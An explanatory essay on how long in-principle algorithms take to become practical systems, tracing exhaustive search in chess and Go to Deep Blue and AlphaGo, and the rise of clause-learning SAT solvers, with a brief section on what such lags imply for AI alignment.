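# How long it takes to turn an in-principle algorithm into a practical system

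## What is a solution in principle, and when does a system count as practical?

A computing problem can have a correct solution on paper for decades before any machine solves it. The method may require more steps than a computer could take in the lifetime of the universe, or data that nobody has collected. Chess, for example, has had a method for perfect play on paper since 1950, but no machine has yet played perfectly.

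Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory solving a problem takes, starts from the same contrast. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a problem is decidable "in principle" if some procedure always halts with the right answer, and feasible "in practice" only if an efficient procedure does so.

An *in-principle solution*, or idealized solution, is a method specified exactly enough for a machine to run, but that needs computing power, data or conditions that nobody has. A *practical system* does the task well enough, on affordable hardware, for people to rely on it. The *lag* is the number of years from the first exact statement of the in-principle solution to the first practical system. All three definitions are open to interpretation, and different interpretations can change the measured lag by decades.

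### Telling an exact method from a vague idea

The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* calls an in-principle solution an "unbounded solution". It proposes testing for one by asking whether you can write pseudocode (a program in informal notation) that would run given only an impossibly large computer.

In the article's example of failure, a theorist defines the ideal chess program as the one that evaluates the ideal goodness of each move. A Greek letter for goodness can make this definition look quite rigorous. A programmer could write the code that draws the board and reads the opponent's moves, but would not know what to write for the module that determines goodness. A bigger computer would not help, because nobody has said what it should compute. Claude Shannon's 1950 proposal to search every legal line of play to its end is a solution in principle, because the rules of chess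 fix every step.

A second in-principle solution comes from mathematics. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) recounts a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel sent to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel asked how hard it is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. The obvious method is to generate every string of that length and check whether any of them is a valid proof. This method will find a proof if one exists, but for a proof of 1,000 binary symbols it has to check 2^1000 strings, more than any computer could get through before the stars die. So mathematicians in 1956 already had an in-principle solution to finding proofs of limited length, but it was of no practical use to them.

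### What exponential time means

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to find a setting of on/off switches that satisfies every rule in a list, or to show that none exists. For example, there might be 100 switches, with each rule of the form "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". The version with at most three switches per rule is called 3-SAT.

The simplest method tries every setting. Each switch has two positions, so 100 switches have 2^100 settings, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that tests a billion settings a second would take about 4 × 10^13 years to try them all, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

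A method takes *exponential time* if its running time multiplies by a fixed factor with each added unit of input. Here the factor is two, so faster hardware helps little: doubling the machine's speed lets it handle only one more switch in the same time. Bringing the 100-switch search down to a year would take about 45 doublings, or ninety years at one doubling every two years. On that faster machine, a search with 110 switches would still take about a thousand years.

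An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The table compares polynomial and exponential running times at a billion steps a second. Its middle column shows a faster method for 3-SAT that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that each added switch multiplies this method's running time by the golden ratio (about 1.618) instead of by two. The figures leave out a further factor that depends on the length of the list of rules.

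| Switches | A method taking *n*³ steps | Monien–Speckenmeyer, about 1.618^*n* | Trying everything, 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 1 hour | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 25,000 years | 4 × 10^13 years |

At 100 switches, the better algorithm cuts the wait by a factor of more than a billion, far more than a decade of faster chips would. But its running time still grows exponentially, and the remaining wait of 25,000 years makes it useless in practice.

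In arithmetic, too, some algorithms are practical and others work only in principle. Euclid's algorithm can determine whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor by computing a series of remainders, at most five per digit, so 2,000 suffice. But a computer that factors one such number by trying divisors in turn may have to go up to the number's square root, around 10^200. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we very probably could not factor some numbers of about this size even with all the equipment and algorithms now available.

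Complexity theorists know that equating "polynomial" with "usable" is a rule of thumb. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^*n* steps would be much faster in practice than one taking *n*^10000. At *n* = 100, the first takes about one step and the second takes 10^20000. Researchers keep the rule because the algorithms people find seldom have running times like either of these.

### NP-hardness and the worst case

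For a great many problems, nobody knows whether some clever method always avoids searching through the possible solutions. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A program can quickly check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs in it, but there are far too many groups of 300 to go through.

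A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The idea of NP-hardness is powerful because a program can quickly rewrite any problem in NP as an instance of 3-SAT, so a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The general form of the Facebook problem is also NP-hard, as are finding the shortest tour through a list of cities and colouring a map with three colours. Computational Complexity puts the number of equivalent problems in the tens of thousands.

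Nobody has a polynomial-time method for any of them, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question, still open in early December 2026. Most researchers expect that none exists. In November, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%, up one point after AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. If P = NP were proved instead, practical methods could still lag behind the proof. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

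NP-hardness is a statement about the *worst case*. Formally, the worst-case running time of a method is

$$t(n) = \max\{\text{time}(x) : |x| = n\},$$

the longest it takes on any input *x* of size *n*. One nasty input is enough to set this number, even if the method races through all the rest. People who schedule conference sessions or lay out circuit boards also have SAT problems to solve, and nobody designed theirs to be nasty. A method can therefore be hopeless by the worst-case measure and useful every working day, and the theorem that says "hopeless" gives no hint of how often this will happen.

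### Four ways to fall short of practice

Exponential search is the most familiar reason an in-principle solution isn't practical. Faster hardware helps little, so someone has to find a better algorithm, settle for an *approximation* (a method that needs less computation but gives up exactness, certainty or generality), or discover that the inputs people care about are easier than the worst ones.

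Huge constant factors make a different sort of gap, and a good example is only weeks old. Until October 2026 many results in complexity theory rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. It is false. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gave a method whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of switches. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, and OpenAI proved the same result independently. Cook quotes the bound from a simplified version by Shiva Kintali. For *n* switches, *m* rules and any fixed ε above zero, the running time is at most

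$$C_\varepsilon\,(n+m+1)^{c_\varepsilon}\,2^{\varepsilon n}.$$

When ε is 0.01, the exponential part for 100 switches shrinks from 2^100 to 2. But the formula places no limit on C_ε or c_ε, so the algorithm may still be impractical.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search, which tries everything, on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules, in the terms used above). That threshold has nearly 40,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Although the theorem overturned a central conjecture, the algorithm will never save time in practice. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms. Many constant factors are much smaller, and ordinary engineering or a few years of cheaper chips can offset them.

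More computing power can't make up for missing data. A programmer can write a complete program that learns to recognise tumours from a million labelled scans even if doctors have labelled only a few hundred so far. The program may take little computation to run, but it can't become practical until somebody pays for the labelling. How long that takes depends much more on budgets and institutions than on mathematics.

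The remaining gap is an assumed component that nobody can build. This is a borderline case of an in-principle solution, because sometimes the component has no specification. *unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that chooses actions by their expected reward but might also damage its own hardware, for instance by dropping an anvil on its head. A theorist can claim to handle this by adding a residual term to the formula for the value of all effects on the agent's own machinery, without ever explaining how to compute it. That fails the pseudocode test, so there is no in-principle solution yet and the lag has not begun. According to the article, one warning sign is that a paper proposing such a solution was very easy to write.

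In other cases the component is well defined, but the assumption is the problem. Suppose an agent must approve its own successor by simulating it exactly. The simulator has to be larger than what it simulates, so the method works only for successors weaker than the agent and can't support self-improvement. Doubling the agent's computing power doesn't help, because the successor's can double too. Progress requires a new idea about how to trust a system without simulating it, and nobody can plan when that idea will arrive.

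### Three dates instead of one

There are at least three ways to date when people first had a technology. The *specification date* is the year someone first stated the method exactly. The *prototype date* is the year of the first working version, however slow or fragile. The *practical date* is the year of the first practical system. The lag is the time from the specification date to the practical date, and the prototype date divides it into the time it took to get the method to work at all and the time it took to get it to work well enough.

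*Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, a post on the technology-history blog The Roots of Progress, argues that a device too weak, expensive or unreliable for real use might as well not exist. Hero's engine, a steam-driven turbine from antiquity, did spin, but by one analysis James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. Electric light bulbs existed before Thomas Edison's, but they cost too much or burned out too soon. This standard seems right for dating when a system became practical. It goes too far if it is used as a reason to ignore prototypes, because the time between a working demonstration and a usable product is often most of the wait. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives an example in *Deployment at scale takes decades*. In 1987 Brooks sat through a talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. People began to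 think of such cars as practical only twenty years later, with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars in 2007. Even then only opinion had changed, and no product was on sale yet.

The choice of starting point can matter even more. The Roots of Progress treats the ENIAC of 1945 as the first practical computer because it multiplied over 2,000 times faster than its electromechanical predecessor. The lag is more than a century if counted from Charles Babbage's designs of the 1830s, 38 years from the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907, which made the necessary speed possible, and about a decade from the exact theory of computation that Alan Turing and others worked out in the 1930s. Babbage's design was unfinished and the amplifier is only a component, so by the definition of the specification date, the count should start from the 1930s theory. A writer who wanted to show that ideas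 take a century to mature could still start from Babbage's designs without stating anything false.

End dates are also ambiguous, mostly because people confuse practical use with wide adoption. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, and by Brooks's account commercial versions were shipping 15 years later. Microsoft adopted Linux, the free version of Unix, only in 2012. The wait is 15 years if it ends with commercial versions and 43 if it ends with Microsoft's adoption. The earlier date fits a practical system, since customers were already relying on the product.

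The time also depends on how well the system must perform to count as practical. People usually quote 47 years for chess, counting from Shannon's paper to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The count would be much shorter for someone who only wanted a decent opponent.

### Why the lag matters for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. According to *unbounded analysis*, nobody knows how to write a program that would be a "nice" AI, even on a computer larger than could physically exist. The problem as a whole therefore has no specification date yet. Some alignment theorists look for an idealized solution first, reasoning that if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, certainly nobody can solve it with less.

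Suppose researchers find an in-principle method for aligning powerful AI systems in 2030. A practical version would arrive in 2077 if the lag resembles the one for championship chess, or around 2040 if it resembles the one for the electronic computer. Chess players lost nothing by waiting, but an alignment method has to be usable by the time people build powerful AI systems. If theory delivers only idealized solutions at first, the length of the lag determines whether usable ones arrive in time.

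## How did chess and Go get from exhaustive search to champion-level play?

Chess programs reached the world champion's level with a cut-down version of a method that would play perfectly if anyone could run it in full. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described both versions. The full method lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from the endings to find the best first move. Every line eventually ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw.

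Shannon then estimated how long an exhaustive search would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives 10^120. At one line of play per microsecond, Shannon wrote, the first move would take over 10^90 years, though the same figures actually give about 3 × 10^106. A dictionary of the right move in every position would avoid the search but would need about 10^43 entries.

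Shannon therefore settled for "a skilful game", rejecting Edgar Allan Poe's assumption that a machine able to win sometimes could as easily win always. The program would look only a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached with an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates which side is ahead. Shannon's example was

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M.$$

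K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn, M is the number of legal moves, and Δ means White's count minus Black's. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. The matchstick game Nim has an exact formula, and Westinghouse had already exhibited a machine that used it to play perfectly. Shannon thought chess would probably never have such a formula.

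### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

*Minimax* is the rule for passing scores back up the tree of moves. Black is assumed to choose the reply that gives the lowest score, so White picks the move for which that lowest score is highest. Shannon illustrated it with three White moves and three Black replies to each, and the table has the same layout. Its nine scores are made up, but the values in the last column match Shannon's.

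| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +5, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +6 | −7 |
| C | +4, −6, 0 | −6 |

Move B could lead to +6, the best score in the table, but Black would never allow it, so White should play A and expect +1. A deeper search alternates the two steps, so for two moves a side, White computes max min max min *f*.

*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer while scoring fewer positions. Suppose a program reads the table from left to right. After row A, it has found that White can get +1. The first score in row B is −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse after that move. That is worse than +1, so the program skips the other two replies. In row C, the +4 doesn't rule the move out, but the −6 does, so the program skips the last reply. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and would have scored only five if the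 −6 had come first.

With *b* moves in each position and a search *d* half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one player), the smallest number of final positions that alpha-beta can get away with is

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1.$$

For the small table this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess, with 35 moves per position and a depth of eight half-moves, plain minimax has to score 35^8 positions, about 2.3 × 10^12. With alpha-beta, the number can be as low as about 3 million.

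Pruning returns exactly the value that full minimax would find. It saves the most work when the program tries the best move first every time, but a program that could do that wouldn't need to search. Programmers rely on guesses, such as trying captures before quiet moves, and a bad enough ordering saves nothing. Even perfect ordering would only reduce Shannon's 10^120 lines to about 10^60, which would still take about 10^46 years to search at one per microsecond. Champion-level chess also needed the evaluation function, which makes the method inexact.

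### From Shannon's sketch to Deep Blue

Shannon didn't expect a simple depth-limited program to play well. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at a speed Shannon called "very optimistic". The program would also stop searching in the middle of exchanges, counting a captured queen but not the recapture. Shannon proposed evaluating only quiet positions and searching forceful moves, such as checks and captures, more deeply than others.

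Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did both on a very large scale. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) trace the machine to earlier ones that they and others built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s.

| Machine | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought (1988) | about 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play |
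| Deep Blue, first version (1996) | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 2–4 |
| Deep Blue, second version (1997) | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. In three minutes it could search every line to an average depth of about 12 half-moves, and forcing lines further. At its average speed, it examined about 23 billion positions in that time. Plain minimax would have got only partway through the seventh half-move after examining that many positions.

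Beating Kasparov also took a better evaluation function. After losing in 1996, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but it considered the search good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. The number of features grew from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and the team added several because of specific mistakes in the 1996 games. One rule gave a rook partial credit for standing behind its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture something and leave the file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this rule was critical in the second game of the rematch.

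Deep Blue also drew on human games. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions by hand. Beyond these, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games added a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen. For endgames, the machine had a small part of Shannon's dictionary, covering every position with five or fewer pieces. None of the openings prepared specially for Kasparov came up, and the endgame databases played no critical role. The team did not credit the win to any single factor.

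*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) estimates that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two positions a second. Their match was still close, so Kasparov's judgement must have made up for a great deal of search. Presumably a program with better judgement could have played as well on a much smaller machine.

### How much of the wait was for hardware?

Progress in chess engines is unusually easy to study because people can still run the old ones. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) matched Rebel 6, a strong engine of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13, a leading engine of 2021, on the same modern processor. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest.

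Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of the time. The chess program Rebel was rated 2415 on a Pentium PC from 1994. Match results imply a rating of about 2689 on a modern machine, which gave it roughly 200 times as much computation per move. Stockfish, a newer program, was rated 3630. New hardware therefore closed 274 points, or 23%, of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the 1994 PC and Stockfish, and hippke attributes the other 77% to better algorithms.

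That split probably overstates the software's share, because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last. The split looks more even when measured in computation. Stockfish 13 played level with Rebel when it searched about 20,000 positions a move against Rebel's 16 million, so the newer program was equivalent to an 800-fold increase in speed, while the hardware had become about 200 times faster. Over a shorter period, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times the computation to match Stockfish 13, while home computers became about 8 times faster. These figures are all rough, because the Rebel estimate combines ratings from different lists and the Stockfish games were all fast.

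hippke had earlier tried the reverse, a new engine at old speeds. Cut down to the speed of a 1997 home computer, Stockfish 8, released in 2016, still rated about 3,000, while Kasparov's rating in 1997 was around 2,860. By the same estimate it would have dropped to Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz PC from 1994. Ratings from games between engines don't translate exactly into human ones, so the year could easily be off.

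Still, it seems that ordinary home computers were fast enough for champion-level chess at about the time IBM was building a supercomputer for it, but lacked a good enough program. Some of the later improvement in software depended on better hardware, so even a clever programmer in 1994 might not have been able to write Stockfish. Its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and they had far faster machines to do this on.

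### Why the recipe failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. An exhaustive search would have to cover about 10^360 games of Go or 10^124 games of chess. Both are infeasible, so the difference in size explains little.

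The difference between chess and Go matters much more when the search is shortened. Looking eight half-moves ahead with ideal pruning means examining about 3 million positions in chess and 7.8 billion in Go, where eight stones decide very little in a game of 150 moves.

Evaluating positions was the worse problem. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a decent first guess at who is winning. In Go, all stones are alike, and whether a group survives can depend on fighting still dozens of moves away. Before AlphaGo, researchers generally believed that Go was too complex for a usable evaluation function.

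Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006, doesn't need an evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and each of these playthroughs is called a rollout. If Black wins 620 of 1,000 rollouts, the position scores 0.62 for Black. The moves in each rollout are poor, but the final result is easy to count, and the average gives some indication of how good the position is.

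The program uses tree search to choose which positions to run rollouts from. In each round it follows the most promising moves down the tree, adds a new position at the bottom, plays a rollout from there, and updates the average result of every move along the path. Good moves get more visits, so the tree grows deepest below them. As the number of rollouts increases without limit, the program's choice of move converges to perfect play. With the number of rollouts that real computers could run, programs reached strong amateur level. Pachi, the best open-source one, ran 100,000 rollouts a move and ranked as a 2-dan amateur, well short of a professional.

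### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero added

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples. A *policy network* proposes likely moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 possible moves. A *value network* estimates who will win, giving the search the evaluation function that Go programs had lacked.

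The team trained the policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44%. A copy then improved by playing against past versions of itself, and won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search.

The value network was harder to train. When the team used whole games, the network memorised their outcomes, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking a single position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on training games and 0.234 on new ones. The network came close to the accuracy of rollouts played by the strong policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

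During the search, AlphaGo picks the move *a* in position *s* that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries moves with a high *P* early, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so later visits depend more on the results. AlphaGo scores each new position by mixing the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. An equal mix played better than either one alone.

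AlphaGo's policy network took 3 milliseconds per position, while Deep Blue could search about 380,000 positions in the same time. But the moves the network suggested were good enough to make up for its slowness. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It then beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, a result that Silver and colleagues note had been thought at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

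AlphaGo had first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in 2017, was given only the rules and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing itself. The thousands of hand-tuned features in Deep Blue had taken more human work than any other part of it. AlphaZero replaced them with what it learned from self-play, which required computation rather than work by grandmasters.

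### Perfect play is still missing

None of these programs plays perfectly, and chess remains unsolved. Researchers call a game *ultra-weakly solved* if they know the result of perfect play but not a strategy for reaching it, *weakly solved* if they also know such a strategy from the starting position, and *strongly solved* if they know the result for every position that can arise.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues' checkers program, Chinook, was already much stronger than any human by 1996, but they took another eleven years to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw (*Checkers is solved*, 2007). The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Working backwards from the end, the team computed the exact result of all 3.9 × 10^13 positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward through roughly 10^14 positions to connect the opening to this database.

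Most of the saving came from skipping positions that could not affect the result. The solution is therefore a weak one, meaning that the program never loses from the starting position, but the proof doesn't always show how to punish an opponent's mistake. The databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, up to 1996, but better hardware let the team redo them in a month in 2001.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that Othello, too, is a draw, after a modified version of an existing alpha-beta program searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. Shannon's full method now runs on ordinary computers for smaller games. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports that a minimax search with alpha-beta pruning and no depth limit solved all 15,765,750 deals of a small card game in 92 minutes. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) presents a complete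 look-up table for Connect Four, which people had thought infeasible to produce.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has 10^40 to 10^50 positions, about the square of the number for checkers. Takizawa suggests chess as the next big game to solve but expects that faster computers may not be enough without new theory. So far, exact play is known only for endings and smaller versions of the game. Databases cover endings with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes, and *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proved that a miniature version of chess is a draw.

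Go has still been solved exactly only on tiny boards. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes on six processor threads, where the previous best program had needed more than five hours. They also solved most boards of up to 30 points. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and they consider even 6 × 6 out of reach without a qualitative advance. If that trend held, the full 361-point board would need at least 10^100 times as much work as 6 × 6.

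An exact answer also depends on the details of the rules, which matter much less for a program that only has to play well. On a 4 × 7 Go board, Black wins all 28 points under one common simplification of the rule against repeating positions. Kharma and Schintke found that Black wins by only 12 under the stricter rule.

### The dates for chess and Go

Chess and Go have the same specification date. Shannon wrote about chess, but exhaustive search works for any game that must end and in which nothing is hidden from the players, so applying it to Go required no new idea. The prototype date for each game is when the first program could play a full game. Both programs were weak.

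| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Specification date | 1950 | 1950 |
| Prototype date | 1957 | 1968 |
| Practical date (champion-level play) | 1997 | 2016 |
| Lag | 47 years | 66 years |

The practical dates are generous, since a practical system is supposed to run on affordable hardware. Deep Blue was a one-off supercomputer, and the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips*, thought that a redesigned chip might let a desktop PC beat the champion. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on an ordinary PC without special chips. Measured to that match, the lag for chess is 56 years.

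The lag is much shorter when counted from a later starting point. Alexander Wissner-Gross gets 14 years for Deep Blue by counting from a refinement of alpha-beta published in 1983. AlphaGo came ten years after Monte Carlo tree search. Both figures count from the method that eventually worked, which nobody could have identified in 1950.

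## How did logic solvers become useful on a problem that is exponential in the worst case?

When a modern solver for the satisfiability problem (SAT) finishes, its answer is exact, whereas chess programs reached champion strength by giving up exact answers. Every SAT solver in common use still takes exponential time on some formulas, but engineers rely on these programs to check chip designs, using formulas with tens of thousands of true-or-false variables.

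Logicians call the switches in a SAT problem *variables*, which can be true or false, and the rules *clauses*. Each clause is a list of *literals* joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give a small example, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3).$$

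Making x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false satisfies all four clauses, so the formula is *satisfiable*. To show that a formula with *n* variables is *unsatisfiable*, a solver has to rule out all 2^*n* settings.

### The first procedures

Davis and Putnam, in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* (1960), wanted a machine to prove mathematical theorems. Their method assumed that a theorem was false, wrote out a growing list of concrete consequences, and periodically tested whether these contradicted each other. Each test was a SAT problem. A truth table, which lists every combination of true and false values, became infeasible after about ten consequences.

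Their test had three rules. If a clause had only one literal, the test made that literal true and simplified the rest. If a variable appeared only with a negation, or only without one, the test deleted every clause that contained it, because one value of the variable satisfied them all. Otherwise, the test eliminated a variable by pairing each clause that contained it with each clause that contained its negation, and joining what was left of the two after removing the variable.

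Eliminating x₁ from the formula above means pairing the first clause with the second and third. The first pair gives x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which is always true, so it can be deleted. The other pair gives x₂ ∨ x₃, which is already the fourth clause, so only that clause remains. The second rule deletes it. No clauses are left, so the formula is satisfiable.

Davis and Putnam pointed out that the procedure takes at most 2(*R* − 1) steps for *R* variables. However, a single step can greatly lengthen the list of clauses. If a variable appears in ten clauses and its negation in another ten, eliminating it replaces 20 clauses with up to 100, and the next elimination starts from the longer list. They expected such growth to be rare in practice, and their test case was encouraging. In under half an hour, they proved by hand a formula that an earlier program by Paul Gilmore had failed to prove in 21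 minutes on an IBM 704 computer.

Davis, Logemann and Loveland programmed the procedure on an IBM 704, as described in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (1962). The elimination rule made the formulas grow too fast for the machine's memory, so they replaced it with *splitting*. The program assumes that a variable is true and works on what remains. If that leads to a contradiction, it goes back and assumes that the variable is false. Only one of the two cases has to be in memory, and the other is stored on magnetic tape. This method, called *backtracking search*, saves memory but can take exponential time, because each split can double the number of cases.

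The new program proved Gilmore's formula in under two minutes. It failed to prove that a left inverse in a group is also a right inverse, an elementary algebra exercise that a person can write out in eight short lines. The program needed at least 3,003 consequences for that proof and had room for about 1,300. For another theorem, the number needed varied from 500 to 5,000 depending on the order of the punched cards. Davis and colleagues called their results "somewhat disappointing".

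### Cook's theorem

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook gave a reason to expect no fast general method. He proved in effect that SAT is *NP-complete*, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. Leonid Levin proved this independently.

The proof takes a program that checks proposed solutions to a problem and describes its run as a formula. The formula has variables for the contents of each memory cell at each step of the check, clauses that make each step follow from the one before, and a last clause that requires the program to accept. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the problem has a solution, and if the check takes polynomial time, the formula has polynomial size.

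Cook's theorem also means that a good SAT solver can solve thousands of other problems, once somebody translates them into clauses. For the next twenty years, though, no solver was good enough to make this worthwhile on a large scale. Sharad Malik, in *The Quest for Efficient Boolean Satisfiability Solvers*, put the capacity of a leading 1992 method at about 300 variables.

### Learning from a conflict

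The breakthrough was *clause learning*. A formula with five variables and seven clauses is enough to show how it works:

1. ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e
2. ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e
3. ¬c ∨ d
4. c ∨ d ∨ e
5. ¬a ∨ d ∨ ¬e
6. ¬b ∨ c ∨ e
7. a ∨ b

No single clause fixes a variable, so the solver has to guess. It makes *a* true and then *b* true, and neither guess forces another value. It then makes *c* true, which leaves clause 3 with only one literal that can still be true, so *d* must be true. Clause 1 then forces *e* to be true. Computer scientists call this chain of forced values *unit propagation*. But clause 2 requires *e* to be false, which is a *conflict*.

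A backtracking solver would simply change its last guess and make *c* false. A clause-learning solver first works out which values caused the conflict. Clauses 1 and 2 can't both hold if *a* and *d* are true, whatever *e* is, so the solver adds

8. ¬a ∨ ¬d

to the list. This clause follows from the others and so removes no solutions. It doesn't contain *b*, because the guess about *b* had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver therefore undoes its guesses about both *c* and *b* and returns to the point where only *a* had a value. This is a *backjump*.

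With *a* still true, clause 8 forces *d* to be false, clause 3 forces *c* to be false, and clause 4 forces *e* to be true. These values violate clause 5. The only guess still in place is that *a* is true, so the solver learns the one-literal clause ¬*a* and never tries making *a* true again. Clause 7 now forces *b* to be true. The solver guesses that *c* is true, clause 3 forces *d* to be true, and all the clauses hold.

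This took two conflicts. A solver that only backtracks, taking the variables in alphabetical order and trying "true" first, reaches five conflicts before it rules out *a* being true. In four of them *a* and *d* are both true, and clause 8 would have prevented all but the first of these. The waste can grow exponentially with the number of irrelevant guesses. With 20 in place of *b*, plain backtracking could repeat the same conflict about a million times.

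João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah combined conflict analysis, learning and backjumping in their 1996 solver GRASP. The advantage is partly theoretical. Fichte and colleagues explain that a clause-learning solver's run corresponds to a proof that can reuse each derived clause. For some formulas, such proofs are exponentially shorter than those that correspond to plain backtracking.

### What Chaff added

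*Chaff* (Moskewicz, Madigan et al., 2001) kept GRASP's basic design and made it much faster. The paper reported that solvers usually spent over 90% of their time on unit propagation. A simple solver updates a count for every clause containing a literal that has just become false. But a clause with ten literals forces an assignment only once nine of them are false, so most of these updates are useless.

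Chaff instead *watches* two literals in each clause, neither of them false. The solver checks the clause again only when one of them becomes false. It then searches the clause for another literal to watch, and if there is none, the other watched literal must be true. The watched literals don't need to change when the solver backtracks, so undoing a guess takes almost no work.

Chaff also had a way of choosing guesses that takes little computation. It keeps a score for each literal, adds one whenever a new clause contains that literal, and regularly divides all the scores by a constant. Literals from recent conflicts therefore have the highest scores, and the solver guesses those first. On the hardest problems, this rule alone made the solver about ten times faster.

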